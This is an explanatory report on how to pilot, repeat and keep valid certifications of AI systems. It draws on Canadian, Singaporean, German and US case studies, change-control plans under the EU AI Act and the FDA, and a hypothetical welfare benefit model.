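Volunteers are usually better prepared than the companies that will apply later, so a pilot with only volunteers makes a scheme look easier to pass than it is. The organiser should try to include at least one product that ought to fail, because a pilot in which every product passes doesn't show whether the scheme would reject a bad one.

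An assessor who helps a company write its procedures and then judges them is partly judging its own work. This is tempting in a pilot because everyone is there to learn. If a participant needs help, somebody else should give it, and the organiser should record how much help the participant received.

To find out whether a scheme improves anything, the organiser needs a baseline, a measurement taken before the assessment. The baseline should not use the scheme's own questions, since a company will answer those better the second time just from knowing what the assessor wants.

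The pass rule also has to be set before the results are known. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) includes both strong and weak pass rules, from a test of software that scores job candidates' interview answers. The testing firm, Fairly AI, gave invented candidates of different sexes and races the same answers and compared their scores. One rule required each group's impact ratio to be at least 80%, the usual American threshold, which a biased product could clearly fail. Another required good answers to score above the average and bad answers below it. Software that gave every good answer 51 points and every bad one 49 would pass, though it would be of little use to an employer. A third rule required the scores to stay within an "acceptable range" of another AI model's, but the case study doesn't state the range.

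Finally, the organiser should agree with the participants what to publish, including what happens if a product fails.

### Canada's trial of a draft standard

The Standards Council of Canada accredits the country's assessment bodies. To prepare for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, it ran a pilot in 2023 using a draft of the standard. Its *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes two assessments of ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta with more than 5,000 staff. The accounting firm EY assessed the organisation against the draft standard. The Responsible AI Institute (RAI Institute), a non-profit with corporate members, assessed one of ATB's AI systems against its own certification scheme.

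To measure the effect of the first assessment, the organisers used the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian federal departments fill in before they automate decisions. ATB completed it before and after EY's assessment, an approach called a pre-post design.

The questionnaire produces a raw impact score from questions about the system's use and risks, and a mitigation score from questions about safeguards. Under the federal government's scoring rules, a mitigation score of at least 80% of the maximum reduces the raw impact score by 15%, and a lower one leaves it unchanged. For a system with a raw score of 60, raising the mitigation score from 50% to 75% leaves the final score at 60, but raising it further to 80% cuts the final score to 51. It is therefore hard to interpret a change in one score without knowing the other.

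ATB's mitigation score went up. The Standards Council of Canada's public report doesn't give the size of the increase, and refers readers to a longer report available on request.

#### Difficulties with the draft standard

For both ATB and EY, the hardest part was finding out whether ATB's list of its AI models was complete. Completeness matters because auditors choose what to examine from the list. In a large organisation, staff in many departments may build models or download open-source ones, and suppliers add AI to ordinary business software. The welfare office could have the same trouble if, for example, its case-management software came with a feature that sorts letters by urgency and nobody thought of it as AI.

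EY and ATB also had to discuss what the draft meant by words such as "organization" and "bias". Two assessors could reach opposite findings from the same file if one took bias to mean unequal error rates and the other took it to mean unequal selection rates. The participants passed their concerns to the standard's drafting committee, but the committee could not work them into ISO/IEC 42001.

Several other problems would affect anyone who audits against the standard:

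- ATB couldn't always tell whether the draft required a particular piece of evidence or merely suggested it.
- A company may manage its older models well and its generative AI badly, and the draft gave no clear way to combine the two into one verdict.
- Suppliers may refuse to accept the controls that a customer needs for its own certificate.
- Accounting firms have professional codes of conduct that can get in the way of an ISO assessment.

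Because the pilot used a draft, participants had to join Canada's standards committee to read it, which delayed the project. They also worried that the requirements they were working towards might change.

#### The recommender system

The second assessment covered software that suggests what ATB's staff should discuss next with a customer. According to RAI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*, the institute first adapted its scheme to this use of AI, then reviewed ATB's answers and documents, and finally scored them. Fairly AI helped test the controls that needed more technical expertise. The system received a provisional certification.

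The pilot led the institute to remove or change only about five of its roughly 100 questions. But it covered just one system, which the participants classed as low-risk. Some questions didn't apply to that system, so the institute adjusted the scores it required. Testing a higher-risk system, such as one that affects whether people can pay their rent, might have exposed problems with other questions.

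The roles also overlapped. The RAI Institute wrote the scheme and carried out the assessment, and ATB was a member of the institute and had built its responsible AI practice with the institute's support. According to the Standards Council of Canada, the institute could not coach ATB during the pilot. That rule was sensible, but it couldn't remove the effect of the earlier help, and the institute had no formal auditor of its own.

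#### What one organisation can establish

The pilot is good evidence about usability. An experienced assessor and a well-run financial institution could work through the draft, and they found specific places where it confused them. After the pilot, ATB also made impact assessments a required practice.

One aim of the pilot was to find out whether the draft was clear enough for assessment bodies to apply consistently. The pilot couldn't test this directly because each scheme had only one assessor. The disagreements over basic terms suggest that a second assessor might well have reached different conclusions.

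The higher mitigation score is weak evidence that the standard is effective, because there are at least four other explanations for it:

- ATB filled in the same questionnaire twice and may simply have answered it better the second time.
- EY did more than judge. It turned the draft into specific controls and showed ATB where its practices fell short. The Standards Council of Canada acknowledges that an assessment body would normally be limited to assessing conformity.
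- ATB might have improved its safeguards that year anyway.
- The questionnaire asks about some of the same safeguards that the standard requires, so a company that adopts them for one will score better on the other, whether or not its customers are any safer.

A comparison group would deal with some of this. Suppose ATB's mitigation score had risen from 50% to 70%, while the score of a similar institution that filled in the questionnaire twice without an assessment had risen from 50% to 65%. The estimated effect of the assessment is the difference between the two changes:

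(70 − 50) − (65 − 50) = 5 percentage points

Most of the apparent improvement would then have come from practice with the questionnaire and from other changes in the industry. Even the remaining five points could have come from EY's advice. To separate the effect of the advice from that of certification, the organisers would have needed a third institution that received the advice but no audit.

The Standards Council of Canada writes only of a "potential link" between certification and better handling of AI risks, which is fair. Its suggestion that certification may give small and medium-sized firms a helpful baseline has less support, because no such firm took part in the pilot. Its approach of testing a draft standard against an existing measure is still worth copying, but with more companies and a measure that overlaps less with the standard.

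### Singapore's pilot of technical testing

In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that tested AI applications without assessing management systems or issuing certificates. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, brought together 17 organisations that used generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms. Under the rules in the Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application had to be live or intended for live use. The tester had to be independent of whoever had built or deployed the application, and had to test all of it instead of only the language model inside it.

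The organisers wanted to learn how participants chose which risks to test and how they built the tests. They did not ask to see the results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, which didn't have to fear a public failure. But it means outsiders can't tell how many applications did badly, or whether the tests found anything the deployers didn't already know.

#### Data, judges and experts

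In 13 of the 17 cases, participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Old records needed labels, and sometimes personal details had to be removed first. Ready-made benchmarks were little help with questions such as whether a chatbot had correctly used a company's own documents, and testers used them in only five cases. Many created synthetic data instead. Synthetic data can be useful for producing rare or hostile inputs, but Zaccour and colleagues found that it can hide unfair treatment.

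Language models acted as judges in 13 or 14 of the cases, and people reviewed results in about as many (the report's text and table swap the two counts). Most testers who used automated judges had people check them extensively. The AI Verify Foundation gives two examples of why such checks are necessary. A standard score for "faithfulness" can mean that the source supports an answer, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. A standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, though a summary of a bowel examination that gets the number of polyps wrong could be useless to a doctor.

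The pilot depended heavily on subject experts, who helped to choose the risks, label the data, check the judges and interpret the results. Organisations tended to underestimate how much of the experts' time this would take. At the welfare office, the experts would be the investigators, who already have more files than they can handle.

Most testers used only a few hundred test cases. Many participants reported 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours. Results from so few cases can't support claims about rare failures, and even specialists can underestimate how many cases are needed. Detecting a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, but a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes in a guest article in the report that it takes about 10,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure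 at least once is only 63%.

#### Two of the tests in detail

AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) covers FinMate, an assistant for staff who investigate possible money laundering. The foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) covers software at Changi General Hospital that summarises reports on bowel examinations and recommends when patients should return.

| | FinMate | Hospital summaries |
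|---|---|---|
| Tester | Resaro | SoftServe |
| Test cases | 400 written case summaries and 300 chatbot questions | About 100 anonymised patient records |
| Source of the right answers | Synthetic alerts with known facts | Labels from medical experts |
| Effort | About 150 hours | About 30 hours |
| Published scores | None | None |

FinMate's maker had no real client data, so Resaro tested it on synthetic alerts. Of the 400 summaries, 200 were in English, 100 were in Mandarin, and 100 came from data deliberately damaged with errors such as negative ages. FinMate didn't present facts in a consistent format, so Resaro wrote its own software to extract them and compare them with the right answers. A bug in that software could make FinMate look better or worse than it was, and a second tester would probably have written the software differently.

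At the hospital, the AI had to extract eight facts from the reports and then apply an American guideline to recommend a follow-up. SoftServe checked the facts and the recommendation separately. Sometimes the recommendation was right although some of the facts were wrong, because different findings can lead to the same advice. For instance, the AI could miscount the polyps and still recommend the right date because one of them was large. Testing only the final recommendation would have missed such errors, which might lead to the wrong advice for another patient.

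SoftServe also found that its own version of the guideline left out some unusual cases. It had planned to check whether the experts' answers were consistent with one another, but did not do so during the pilot. Both are useful warnings for a scheme owner, because a tester's mistake can cause a product to fail a test.

These trials show that outside firms can test real applications in a few weeks, so the pilot is evidence of usability, but it didn't test repeatability. Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot, but nobody could compare their results because PRISM Eval attacked it with hostile prompts while Guardrails AI simulated different kinds of user. Participants asked for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same outcome.

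#### The sandbox that followed

Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) explains that each test lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report, but does not confer regulatory approval. By May 2026 the programme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17 applications, since the latest group had 13. The newer tests cover riskier uses, including an accounting product with autonomous agents and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

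Resaro tested a legal research tool for the Singapore Academy of Law and reports in *Grounding Legal Research* that a small change in the wording of a legal question can change the correct answer. A reliability test that rewords the input and checks for the same output therefore works only if the rewording preserves the meaning. The benefit model's auditors would use this kind of test, so an investigator should confirm that each reworded application still describes the same facts.

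The sandbox has not changed who chooses the tester. According to the AI Verify Foundation's programme page, the organisers introduce the two sides, which then choose each other through commercial discussions. That may be acceptable when everyone is learning and no certificate is being issued, but it would be a poor model for certification, given how the auditors in Gujarat behaved when plants could choose them.

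On 18 May 2026 Singapore's digital minister announced an accreditation programme for AI testers, which the pilot's participants had requested. Accreditation could give buyers some assurance that a tester is competent. But the pilot provided no evidence that two competent testers would agree, so it would help if the programme had applicants test the same AI application and compare their results.

### One model in three laboratories

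The clearest evidence on repeatability comes from a small exercise in late 2024, in which government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public sets of questions. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their results. One set, a reading test, includes some questions that the text doesn't answer. Its F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gives.

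| Institute | School maths, first result | School maths, after comparing code | Reading test, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |

In maths, the American and Singaporean teams had even given the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes shared their code and records and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long they let its reasoning run.

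If a certificate had required 95% in maths, the same model would at first have passed in one laboratory and failed in two. After the correction, it would have passed in two and failed in Britain by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

The differences on the reading test were deliberate. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. A scheme therefore has to specify how hard the tester should try to get a good performance from the model. When testing for a dangerous ability, the assessor wants to know the most the model can do. The benefit product should be tested with the office's own settings, since those determine what happens to applicants.

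Agreeing on methods and registering the plan before a test begins, as the institutes discussed, would prevent many such differences. The institutes could find the cause of this one only because they had kept detailed records. A pilot should also preserve each laboratory's first result. If the two teams compare results and correct their mistakes before they report, the scheme owner will see them agree and won't learn how often a laboratory working alone makes mistakes.

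Agreement on pass or fail can look better than it is when most products pass. Suppose two laboratories each assess the same 100 products, each passes 90 of them, and they give the same verdict on 86. If each had picked its ten failures at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

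A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the second laboratory passed seven of the ten products that the first one failed, so a company whose product failed at the first laboratory could try the second.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes how the institutes' network later extended its joint exercises to safety rules in different languages. The network then extended them to AI agents, according to the European Commission. Agents can take many steps to complete a task, so laboratories have more chances to set up the same test differently.

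NIST's ARIA pilot (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) examined applications at three levels: tests of what the model can do, attacks by red teams, and field tests in which people use the application much as they normally would. The field tests could reveal problems that appear only in ordinary use. In one task, a chatbot had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for keeping protected information private. A second team would still have to evaluate the same application to find out whether the results are repeatable.

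### Trials without a technical test

The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop AI products with guidance from the authorities. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, piloted one in 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, the final report from April 2026, covers about five months of work with two companies that make medical devices. Nobody tested the AI during the pilot. Both products were at an early stage, and neither company had test data that it could lawfully use.

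The companies instead received guidance on how the AI Act overlaps with the rules on medical devices and data protection, and an exit report with recommendations. The organisers learned that they need clear criteria for selecting projects, written confidentiality agreements, and a check before each project starts that suitable data exists. A scheme owner should have all three in place too, because without the data check, dealing with missing data can take up most of a pilot.

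The trial provided evidence of how usable the sandbox procedure was. Its organisers judged it a success but did not measure whether either product became safer. This matters because the Bundesnetzagentur expects that authorities could count an exit report in a company's favour when they later assess its finished product. If the sandbox involved no tests, the assessor should treat the report as evidence that the company understood the rules.

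Kim and colleagues also relied on interviews when they tried out their assurance framework, published in January 2026. They spoke to four people about a private firm's tool for labelling documents and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model could have missed. The firm had not consulted the staff meant to use its tool, and one of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user of the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

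The trial did not include anyone in need of housing, and one of the agency's staff doubted that such people would understand the questions. The researchers collected no data on how well either model performed. Six experts who were asked for their views after a ten-minute presentation generally expected the framework to be usable and effective, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

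Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory. They think a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that follows organisations for years to see whether their systems improve. Their framework does include a separate grade for cases where the assessor had too little access to reach a conclusion, which would be useful in any scheme. Without it, an assessor may feel pressure to give a pass or a fail without enough evidence.

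### A pilot for the benefit model

The welfare office's scheme owner could start by finding out whether two laboratories reach the same results and whether they notice a bad product. Testing a single product can't settle the second question, because nobody knows for certain whether it is sound. To deal with this, the scheme owner can plant faults and check whether the laboratories find them.

The office draws 5,000 past applications at random, and investigators check every one. An engineer who works for neither laboratory then makes 40 versions of the benefit product. On the checked files, 20 versions comfortably meet every limit in the scheme, and each of the other 20 clearly breaks one. Some of the failing versions flag 12% of honest applicants in one district, although the limit is 5%. Others change their decision when a clerk leaves a field blank.

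Both laboratories receive all 40 versions in random order, without knowing how many are faulty. They also get the investigators' notes and have to decide for themselves which applicants count as honest, as they would in a real assessment. For each version they report the rate of wrong flags and a verdict of pass, fail or unable to tell. They can't talk to each other until both have submitted their results.

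Before the laboratories start, the office lists every tool that influences its decisions on benefits, and an outsider compares the list with purchasing records. ATB and EY had a lot of trouble with this check. If the office needs help with its documents, it hires a consultant who has no part in the assessment.

The scheme owner publishes the following rules in advance:

| What the pilot tests | Result that counts as failure |
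|---|---|
| Usability | Either laboratory is unable to reach a verdict on more than four of the 40 versions |
| Repeatability | For any version, the two laboratories' overall rates of wrong flags differ by more than 0.3 percentage points |
| Ability to catch faults | Either laboratory passes more than two of the 20 faulty versions |
| Fairness to good products | Either laboratory fails more than two of the 20 sound versions |

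Both laboratories use the same files, so a gap of 0.3 points means they disagree about roughly 14 applicants, probably because the scheme doesn't define "honest" clearly enough.

A laboratory that misses 5% of such faults would stay within the limit of two mistakes about 92% of the time, while one that misses 30% would do so less than 4% of the time. Together, the rules are strict. Even if both laboratories make the wrong decision on only 5% of versions of either kind, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of them breaks one of the last two rules. That risk is reasonable because the scheme owner can revise the scheme and repeat the exercise with new faults on the same files.

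If the pilot breaks any of the four rules, the scheme owner issues no certificates until a repeat pilot succeeds. Either way, the owner publishes both laboratories' original results and a description of every fault they missed. The software company may remove details that would help competitors, but not the results.

Good results would still not prove that certification helps applicants. To test this, the scheme owner could recruit ten welfare offices and randomly choose five to go through the scheme in the first year, with the other five waiting until the second. Investigators at all ten would check a random 1,000 applications before the start and another 1,000 a year later, without knowing which ones the model had flagged. At best, a study of this size could reliably detect a fall in wrong flags from 5% to 3%, but not one from 3% to 2.5%.

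If wrong flags fall no further at the first five offices than at the other five, the scheme has not shown a benefit large enough for the study to detect. The scheme owner should report that result even if all ten offices say they found the process valuable.

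## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

Even a scheme that does well in its pilot can certify only the product its laboratory tested. Suppose the welfare office in 2029 uses version 3.0 of the benefit product, which also accepts letters from applicants. A language model rented from another supplier extracts facts from each letter, such as the date of a recent move, and the benefit model uses them in its score. An accredited laboratory has certified the whole product for this office.

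### What can change, and who would notice

The software company holds the certificate, but other people make many of the changes that could undermine it.

| What changes | Example | Would the company notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit model | Engineers retrain it on last year's applications | Yes |
| Prompts and tools | Engineers reword the language model's instructions or let it look up addresses | Yes, if they log small edits |
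| The supplier's language model | The supplier replaces it and keeps the old name | Only if the supplier gives notice or the company tests for it |
| Data | The office drops a question from its form | Probably, if the software checks for missing fields |
| Users | Investigators get half as much time for each file | Not unless the office tells it |
| Population | A factory closes and thousands of newly unemployed people apply | Perhaps, from a shift in the scores |
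| Purpose | The office starts stopping payments as soon as a flag appears | Not unless the office tells it |

A part that nobody has changed can also fail when another part changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system monitors patients on the ward afterwards, with looser alarm limits for those the first rated low-risk. The first system's supplier recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. The ward system now receives ratings unlike those it was tested on, so its alarms may get worse. The benefit model could have the same problem if a new language model extracted dates that the old one missed.

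### When the AI Act requires a new assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current user. This is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. One of the Act's recitals gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

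Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE thinks an ordinary update is also likely to fall outside the definition if a plan declared in advance covers it.

Some changes are hard to classify as substantial or not. If the office lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 in the settings menu, the code stays the same, but the model will flag more honest people. CERRE considers a similar change to hiring software ambiguous. If the change were substantial, the office would become the provider and would have to assess the system itself. Stopping payments automatically is also hard to classify, because the system's listed use would still be evaluating eligibility for benefits. CERRE wants guidance on when an expansion within one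 listed use is substantial. Removing the investigator would probably affect compliance with the human oversight rules anyway.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance plan must be. A company could write "we may retrain the model on new data", or name the data, tests and limits. The vaguer plan covers more future changes, so the company would need fewer assessments. Because the benefit product goes through internal control, the company would write the plan, approve it and decide whether each change fits it.

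Small changes can also add up. Five updates that each raise the rate of wrong flags by 0.2 percentage points would take it from 2.3% to 3.3%, past the 3% limit. CERRE suggests periodically checking whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to companies' work.

CERRE's broader advice is to leave routine updates outside the rule. That would mean fewer assessments for Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the members that supported or contributed to its series of papers. But there is a good argument for the advice. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to freeze their AI models once they are on sale. A frozen benefit model would get worse as the applicants changed, and a company that found a fault in one district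 would have a reason not to fix it.

### Change plans that a regulator approves

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews plans for future changes when it authorises a medical device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI. The FDA's December 2024 version sets out three parts:

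- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes and how often the manufacturer expects to make them.
- The modification protocol gives the data, tests and pass marks for each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup for which more data has become available. The device's intended use must stay the same. If an update misses its pass mark, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation before releasing it. The FDA can seize devices that depart from the plan. It also wants manufacturers to state on the label that a plan exists and how users will learn of changes, for instance through a version history.

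On 7 November 2025, the FDA cleared a plan of this kind for Fibresolve, software that analyses lung scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs (FDA, 2025). The manufacturer, Imvaria, may change the model's architecture, add training data, or add inputs such as age, sex and breathing tests, as long as the scan remains an input. Each new version must perform no worse than the previous one, within a margin set in advance.

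Imvaria has since developed a second version that uses age, sex and a breathing test. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, up from 34, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, up from 188. If the breathing test is missing, the software uses the old version.

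The improvement is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the plan only required the new version to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one. With a margin that wide, a few updates that each lost several points might make the device much less accurate, so the plan also requires each update to meet the original accuracy targets. Several of the researchers work for Imvaria, so the manufacturer was testing its own device, though under rules that the FDA had approved.

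*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such a plan in only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 17%. The FDA finalised its guidance only that December, so the share may have risen since. A more lasting limit is that manufacturers can only plan for changes they can foresee.

### Surveillance between assessments

Surveillance has to catch the changes that no plan covers. The certificate should first identify every part that can alter a score, including the language model, its instructions, the form software and the threshold. For files the company controls, the laboratory can record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes whenever the file is edited. The laboratory can't do this for a language model that runs on the supplier's computers. Instead, the company can send the model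 the same 200 invented letters every night and look for unusual changes in the facts it extracts.

Monitoring limits should allow for random variation. In an average week the office receives about 3,850 applications and the model flags 190 of them. That number would rarely fall below 150 or rise above 235 by chance alone, so a count outside this range should prompt a check the same day. Wrong flags take longer to count because investigators must first close the files. A model exactly at the 3% limit would wrongly flag about 475 people a month, and the monthly count would exceed 540 by chance less than once in 50 years.

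The office should also have to report incidents, since it usually hears of them before the company does. The scheme should define incidents concretely, for example as a wrong flag that delays a payment by more than two weeks, or ten complaints from one district in a month. CERRE finds no provision in the AI Act that directly requires someone who modifies a system to tell its original provider, so the contract should require each party to notify the other of changes.

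Some checks should be unannounced, as the PIP case showed. The laboratory could collect the office's logs on any day and compare the hashes with those on the certificate.

The scheme owner can settle most of the consequences in advance, which leaves a laboratory less room to be lenient with a paying customer.

| Event | What the laboratory does | Status of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The company changes the colour of a button | Nothing, but the company logs it | Valid |
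| The company retrains the model under an approved plan | Repeats the planned tests before release | Valid for the new version if it passes |
| Investigators find more than 540 wrong flags in a month | Looks for the cause within two weeks | Valid, with a public notice |
| An untested part is in live use | Retests everything that the part could affect | Suspended until the product passes |
| The company hid a change or missed the deadline for a repair | Ends the certification | Withdrawn |

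A public register should show each certificate's current status and keep the old entries. Someone whose claim the office refused in May needs to know which version of the system was in use then and whether its certificate was valid. The FDA's public entry for Fibresolve includes a field showing that the device has an authorised change plan, and an AI register could include a similar field.

### The supplier replaces the language model

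In June 2029, the supplier tells the software company that it will replace the language model on 1 September and switch off the old one. The company might mistake this for routine maintenance because the benefit model stays the same.

Whether the change is a substantial modification depends first on the company's plan. If the plan covers a new language model and sets limits for it, the company can follow the plan. If it doesn't, the company has to work out whether the change affects compliance, which it can't do without much of the testing. If a new assessment is necessary, the company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves unaffected, according to the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which CERRE cites.

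The laboratory can apply the same principle to its voluntary certificate:

| Evidence from the first assessment | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Audit of how the company handles releases and complaints | Yes, if the company followed its procedures for this change |
| Test of the benefit model alone, with fixed inputs | Yes, but it doesn't show how the model handles facts from the new language model |
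| Rates of wrong flags, overall and by district | No, repeat on the whole product |
| Test with the same facts in a different form | No, repeat with reworded letters |
| Test for scores attached to the wrong file | Repeat, because the connection to the supplier may have changed and software can check the results |
| Test of how investigators respond to a flag | Yes, unless they also read text written by the language model |
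| Error records from live use | Only as background, since they describe the old combination |

For wrong flags, the laboratory can reuse the 5,000 checked applications from the first assessment, 4,750 of them honest, because the company has never seen the files. Suppose the old product flagged 101 of the honest applicants and the new one flags 109. Behind the increase of eight, 26 people gained a flag and 18 lost one. The estimated rise is 8/4,750, or 0.17 percentage points, and its standard error depends only on the people whose result changed:

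√(26 + 18 − 8²/4,750) / 4,750 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that the rise is below 0.4 points (0.17 + 1.645 × 0.14). If the scheme allows a rise of half a point, the new product passes this test. With two separate samples of the same size, the bound would have been about 0.7 points and the product would have failed. The laboratory should still read the 26 new cases. If most of those people wrote in a second language, the product would be unfair in a new way despite the small overall rise.

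Until 1 September, the certificate remains valid for the product with the old language model. If the laboratory hasn't finished by then, the register could read:

> The certificate is suspended from 1 September 2029. The laboratory tested version 3.0 with a language model that is no longer available. The results for wrong flags and reworded letters do not apply to the product with the new model. The audit of the company's procedures remains valid. New results are due by 15 October.

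The office still has to process applications during those six weeks. If the laboratory had also certified a fallback that ignores the letters, much as Fibresolve can work from the scan alone, the office could use that. Otherwise, it could choose files for investigation at random. The company can make a suspension less likely by requiring its supplier to give six months' notice and keep the old model running until the tests are complete.

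### Continuous or fixed-term certification

A fixed-term certificate is simple to understand, but it can quickly become useless. If it ends at the first change and the company updates its product every two months, the office pays for a full assessment and gets two months of cover. If it stays valid for three years regardless of changes, then for most of that time it covers a product that nobody independent has tested. Continuous certification is meant to avoid both problems by collecting evidence and repeating tests as the product changes.

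Automated retests take little work once the laboratory has a set of checked files, because investigators don't have to check the files again for each version. But the files gradually stop resembling those of current applicants. Adding 100 randomly chosen applications a month would keep the set reasonably up to date and use about 12% of the investigators' capacity.

Frequent testing gives a bad product more chances to pass by luck, so the laboratory should limit the number of attempts, publish every attempt and keep the test files secret.

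The assessor's growing involvement is harder to deal with. A laboratory that connects its software to the company's systems and warns engineers about every failed test starts to resemble the company's own quality department. After two years, it may be judging a product it helped design. The auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French sister company grew close to PIP with far less contact.

There is little evidence from actual schemes. *CertifAI*, by the certification company DNV, describes a project on continuous cybersecurity certification that received €3.9 million from the EU and ran from September 2023 to August 2026. DNV and its partners wanted to cut the time and cost of certification, and planned five trials in settings such as rail systems, smart grids and autonomous maritime drones. The description doesn't report any savings or show whether auditors found more faults. DNV also says that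 using AI to monitor certified AI needs further research. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues also designed CertAInty for continuous compliance, but their trials of its test methods don't show whether a certificate stays accurate for years.

Given how little is known, the welfare office would do best with a certificate that lasts two years and includes a change plan approved by the laboratory. Planned updates would go through the paired test, and urgent repairs could go live at once if the register listed them as still being tested. After two years, a different laboratory would draw a new sample and assess the whole product again.

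## What a certificate should attest to for public-sector systems

Benefit applicants who distrust a welfare office's model can't go to another office, as borrowers who distrust a bank's credit model can go to another bank. Keeping the model's certificate up to date doesn't change that. Pupils are in much the same position. 5Rights Foundation's *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children’s data in education technology* points out that children don't get a choice about the products their schools use.

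Public authorities also work under stricter rules than most companies. A shop can do anything the law doesn't forbid, but a welfare office needs legal authority to investigate people or stop their payments. It normally has to give reasons for a decision and tell the person how to appeal.

People who rely on a certificate for a public-sector system might want it to support any of five claims: that the system performs as stated, that it treats groups fairly, that its use is lawful, that the public authority using it governs it well, and that people can contest its results. A laboratory can vouch for performance. It can supply evidence for the other four claims, but a court, a public auditor or an elected body usually has the power to settle them.

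### Performance compared with the alternatives

Tests like those described earlier can support a claim about performance. For a public authority, the certificate should also compare the model with what the office would do without it. At the 3% limit, the 10,000 flagged files contain about 4,300 false claims and 5,700 honest ones. If the office picked 10,000 files at random, its investigators would find about 500 false claims and investigate 9,500 honest people. That is a good argument for the model, but it would be much weaker if experienced staff had found 4,000 false claims the year before by choosing files by hand.

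An accredited laboratory is qualified to attest to these figures, but the authority has to understand them too. When the Netherlands Court of Audit looked for evidence that one government algorithm met the relevant standards, the responsible minister had no information on the algorithm's quality and referred the auditors to the supplier. Officials could come to rely on a certificate in the same way if they file it without reading the test report.

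### Fairness and Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began work in 2021 on a fair way to select welfare applications for investigation. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 data points and learned from historical data, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. An employee of the city's enforcement department then checked the applications it selected. *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post by a technology speaker, describes the 15 criteria as non-sensitive and the model as an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score.

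Although the model left out sensitive characteristics, tests showed that an early version unfairly targeted migrants and men, so the city changed the weight it gave to past cases in training. The register entry listed an analysis of bias by age, country of birth, nationality and other characteristics as an advantage of the new approach.

In 2023 the city tried the revised model on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In early tests, the model had been unfair to men instead. Giving old cases a different weight changes the score of everyone who resembles them, so fixing a bias against one group can harm another.

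A certificate based only on the tests before the pilot would have falsely reassured Amsterdam. A scheme owner could make the benefit model's certificate provisional until the office has results from live use. The live trial would need enough applicants to detect a gap between groups.

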